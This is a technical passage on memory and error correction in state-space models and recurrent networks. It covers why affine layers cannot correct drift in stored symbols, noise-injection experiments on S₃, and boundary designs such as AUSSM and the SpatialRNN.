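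Several affine models reached 1,000 on parity because parity tolerates uncorrected errors. The map that swaps the two stored states is F(h) = −h + c₀ + c₁. Applying it once turns an error δ into −δ, and applying it again turns it back into δ, so the answer stays correct while |δ| is less than half the gap between the states. With k states evenly spaced around a circle, the answer stays correct for angular errors below π/k, which is 90 degrees for C₂ and 30 degrees for C₆.

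The table's figure of 1,000 for the token-gated network on S₃ comes from the best run out of 81 combinations of settings and seeds. At that network's best settings, the average over three seeds was 467, with a standard deviation of 462. The two nonlinear networks reached 1,000 with every seed. They did so again on two further groups, where none of the three affine models that Chung and colleagues tried got past 500. The longest test was 1,000, so the results don't establish whether the nonlinear networks would keep working on longer sequences.

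### How errors grow until the model fails

To test error correction directly, Chung and colleagues added a little noise at step 20 to the state of one-layer models trained on S₃. They then compared each run with an undisturbed one on the same inputs.

| Model | Step of measurement | Median share of the error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| tanh network | 1,000 | 0.000005 |
| State-gated network | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
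| Negative Mamba | 100 | 0.47 |
| Mamba | 60 | 0.26 |
| Token-gated network | 500 | 400 billion |

Mamba and Negative Mamba reduced the error only through their general decay, which also shrinks the differences between stored states. Mamba's figure comes from a model that had not learned the task. In the token-gated network, the error grew by nearly 6% per step, but the network still answered correctly at step 500 because the gap between its states also grew.

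Growth of this kind keeps each new error small relative to the gap, so it can substitute for error correction for a while. But a gap of 1 that grows by 6% per step exceeds the range of single-precision numbers after about 1,600 steps. Over the 60 steps of training, the gap grows only about thirtyfold, so training does little to discourage this growth.

Trained models also make small errors of their own. Chung and colleagues proved that if each pass through a state-preserving sequence adds an error η along the separating directions, these errors add up. With a gap of 1 between two states and a constant error of 0.001 per pass, the state reaches the midpoint after 500 passes. With independent random errors of the same size, it would take about 250,000 passes. An eigenvalue with a slightly wrong angle produces a constant error. How long an affine model can track a state therefore depends on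 how precisely training sets its eigenvalues, and the curse of memory makes this the hardest part of training.

Chung and colleagues measured the ratio of spread to separation in trained models. Spread is the average distance between a hidden state and the mean of all states that stand for the same symbol, and separation is the smallest distance between two such means. If the ratio is above 1/2, a state at the average distance from its own mean may be closer to another symbol's mean.

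Over 107 runs on S₃, the step after which the ratio stayed above 1/2 predicted the length at which the model failed, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. The models failed later, at a median ratio of 0.97. The correlation barely changed for thresholds between 1/2 and 4, but it fell to 0.32 at 1/4.

Some of this agreement is expected, since a classifier must fail once its classes overlap. The noise test is better evidence for the mechanism, and so is a further measurement in Negative Mamba and the token-gated network. At first most of the spread lay in harmless directions, but near the point of failure the spread along the separating directions became larger. Chung and colleagues could not measure the average error per pass in a trained model, so the exact form of their formula for the time to failure remains untested.

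They acknowledge that all the tasks are small and synthetic, and that the results don't imply that affine models fail at the lengths they were trained on or suit language poorly. They extend the proof to cases where several hidden states represent the same symbol, as long as the average state differs between symbols. Even if the averages coincide, a network that permutes a finite set of hidden states still doesn't correct errors, because enough repetitions of the permutation return every state to its place, and the original proof applies to the repeated map.

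### What the layers in between can repair

Deep SSMs have nonlinear functions between their recurrences, and these can round a slightly wrong value to the nearest valid one. But the rounded value goes only to the next layer, not back into the state it came from, so the error remains in the state and can grow. The rounded value is correct as long as this error stays below the rounding threshold.

In a stack of layers, the neutrality theorem still holds for the lowest layer whose state differs between two stored symbols, however many nonlinear layers lie above it. Everything below it is the same in both cases, so the layer receives the same inputs and applies the same affine map to both states. A second layer can correct its own state with information from the first. If the first layer's state represents "odd", it can set the second layer's gate and input so that the second state moves towards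 its own code for "odd", but the second layer then depends on the first to hold the symbol.

Extra units can preserve a bit for longer even without error correction. Averaging n independent copies of the bit reduces random errors by a factor of √n, so random drift takes about n times as long to reach the threshold. Averaging does not reduce an error that all copies share.

A model can correct its stored value only if the rounded value feeds back into it. A model that outputs its current answer and reads it back as its next input can do this, because the new input can overwrite the state. Fathi and co-authors used a similar idea in 2024, re-encoding the state from time to time to counter drift in other linear models. Chung and colleagues point out that re-encoding works here only if it restores the right symbol, since a valid state can represent the wrong one.

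The nonlinearity can also go into the recurrence. On S₃, single-layer networks reached 1,000 with tanh, rectified linear units, pairwise maxima or minima, and an operation that sorts the state in pairs. Two normalizations that rescale the whole state failed, probably because they treat the separating directions almost alike. Each operation except tanh was tried with only one setting and three seeds, so a failure may reflect poor tuning. With any such nonlinearity, a processor can no longer merge neighbouring updates in parallel.

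### Bifurcations without new attractors

In ordinary recurrent networks, memory can appear suddenly during training, as it does when the weight of the tanh neuron passes 1. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019) notes that recurrent weights usually start very small, so the network has few fixed points and training has to create more. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) traced this process in a network of 81 neurons, where new potential memories arose through bifurcations. Eisenmann and colleagues linked such bifurcations to jumps in the loss.

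This account doesn't apply to a linear layer with fixed eigenvalues. Under a constant input, the scalar recurrence has a single fixed point, which moves further from zero as λ approaches 1. Beyond λ = 1, the state diverges. No second attractor appears, so the layer can gain long memory only as λ gradually approaches 1. In the LRU, training can't push λ past that boundary.

Linear and nonlinear networks show the same difference when their eigenvalues are complex. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) followed the fixed points of a nonlinear network through training. They stayed stable during a long period of slow learning. Then decaying oscillations appeared, and they became self-sustaining once the largest eigenvalue passed 1 in magnitude. In a linear layer, the oscillations would grow without limit because there is no saturating nonlinearity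 to bound them.

An SSM's loss can still fall abruptly. In the teacher-student task, most of the improvement came as λ rose from 0.9 to 0.99, without any qualitative change in the dynamics. A sudden drop in the loss is therefore not evidence that an SSM has acquired a new attractor.

Gates that depend only on the input don't create a second attractor either. If the same token repeats, the first layer's gates stay constant and its state settles at a single value, provided its factors are below 1. The second layer then receives a constant input and settles too, as does each layer above it. In the LSTM and GRU, the gates also depend on the state, so attractors and bifurcations are possible again.

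The usual search for memory in trained weights, which looks for several resting states, would therefore find nothing in an SSM, even one that holds a symbol for thousands of steps. In S4 or the LRU, the magnitudes of the eigenvalues give the time constants, and the input and output weights show whether the layer writes to a slow mode and reads from it. In Mamba, Δ depends on the text, so one has to run the model to find out which tokens keep the state and which erase it.

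Chung and colleagues propose a measure that works for both fixed and gated layers. It multiplies the transition matrices over a short sequence that should leave the stored symbol unchanged, then takes the product's largest eigenvalue magnitude along the directions that separate the symbols. A value near 1, with symbols that remain distinct, indicates that errors persist at about the same size. A value above 1 indicates that they grow. In an affine layer, a value below 1 means the symbols themselves are moving closer together.

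### Designs that sit on the boundary

If useful eigenvalues must approach magnitude 1 anyway, a designer can fix them there. Karuvally, Keller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs*. Their model, AUSSM, rotates its state by an input-dependent angle. To count ones modulo k, it rotates the state by 2π/k for each one and leaves it unchanged for each zero. The rotations don't change the size of gradients. AUSSM cannot erase its state, so Karuvally and colleagues alternate its layers with Mamba layers, which can erase theirs.

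They prove results about what such a model can represent, and concede that limited precision always causes small deviations. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, AUSSM worked on C₆ for at most 200 steps, although an exact solution exists. If a model learns the 60-degree rotation with an error of 0.001 radians per step, the accumulated error exceeds the permitted 30 degrees after about 520 rotations. The angle remains hard to learn, as with orthogonal matrices.

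Nonlinear networks near the boundary can also become chaotic. In *Between Amnesia and Chaos*, Munigety (2026) trained a simulated network of 20 coupled oscillators. Less friction lengthened its memory, but below a certain level of friction the network became chaotic. At delays of up to about 11 steps, training the oscillators worked better than freezing them and training only the readout, but at longer delays it worked worse. Munigety's formula had put this 11-step limit about five times higher.

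The SpatialRNN, which Salvador-Pomarol, Montanari and colleagues (2026) presented in *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing*, keeps a nonlinearity and still holds gradients near the boundary. Its neurons communicate through a medium that carries waves, and the medium's next state depends on its last two. For a single neuron, a small disturbance p of the medium follows

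p(t) = a·p(t−1) − α·p(t−2)

where a varies with the slope of the nonlinearity and α is fixed. If a stays constant, the eigenvalues solve λ² − aλ + α = 0. Their product is α, and for |a| < 2√α they are complex conjugates, so both have magnitude √α. The input can change how fast the disturbance oscillates but not how fast it fades. Setting α = 1 puts the eigenvalues on the unit circle.

Salvador-Pomarol and colleagues point out that this guarantee doesn't cover inputs that change a from step to step. For example, if a is 1.9 for two steps and 0 for the next, and this pattern repeats, the disturbance grows by a factor of 3.5 every three steps. They found no such growth in a trained network, where gradients changed by only about 6% over 783 steps.

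The SpatialRNN copied five short patterns after a delay with about 99% accuracy, even on the longest sequences tested, 1,024 steps. On permuted MNIST it reached 96.3%, the best of the single-layer networks compared, though the HiPPO network had reached 98.3% in 2020. It used far fewer parameters than an LSTM or GRU. In a third test, the network received a small colour image row by row, followed by noise up to step 1,000. Accuracy was only 57.8%, but it didn't depend on how much noise followed.

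The last result shows that a network on the boundary can learn to keep noise out of its memory, but it does not show that the network can remove an error that has already got in. With α = 1, one step of the medium maps the pair (p(t−1), p(t−2)) to (p(t), p(t−1)) by a matrix with determinant 1, whatever the value of a. Each step therefore preserves the area of any region of possible states, so no region can shrink onto an attractor. If the medium contracts errors in one direction, it must stretch them in another. Blocks with α < 1 can contract errors in every direction, but their gradients fade as well.
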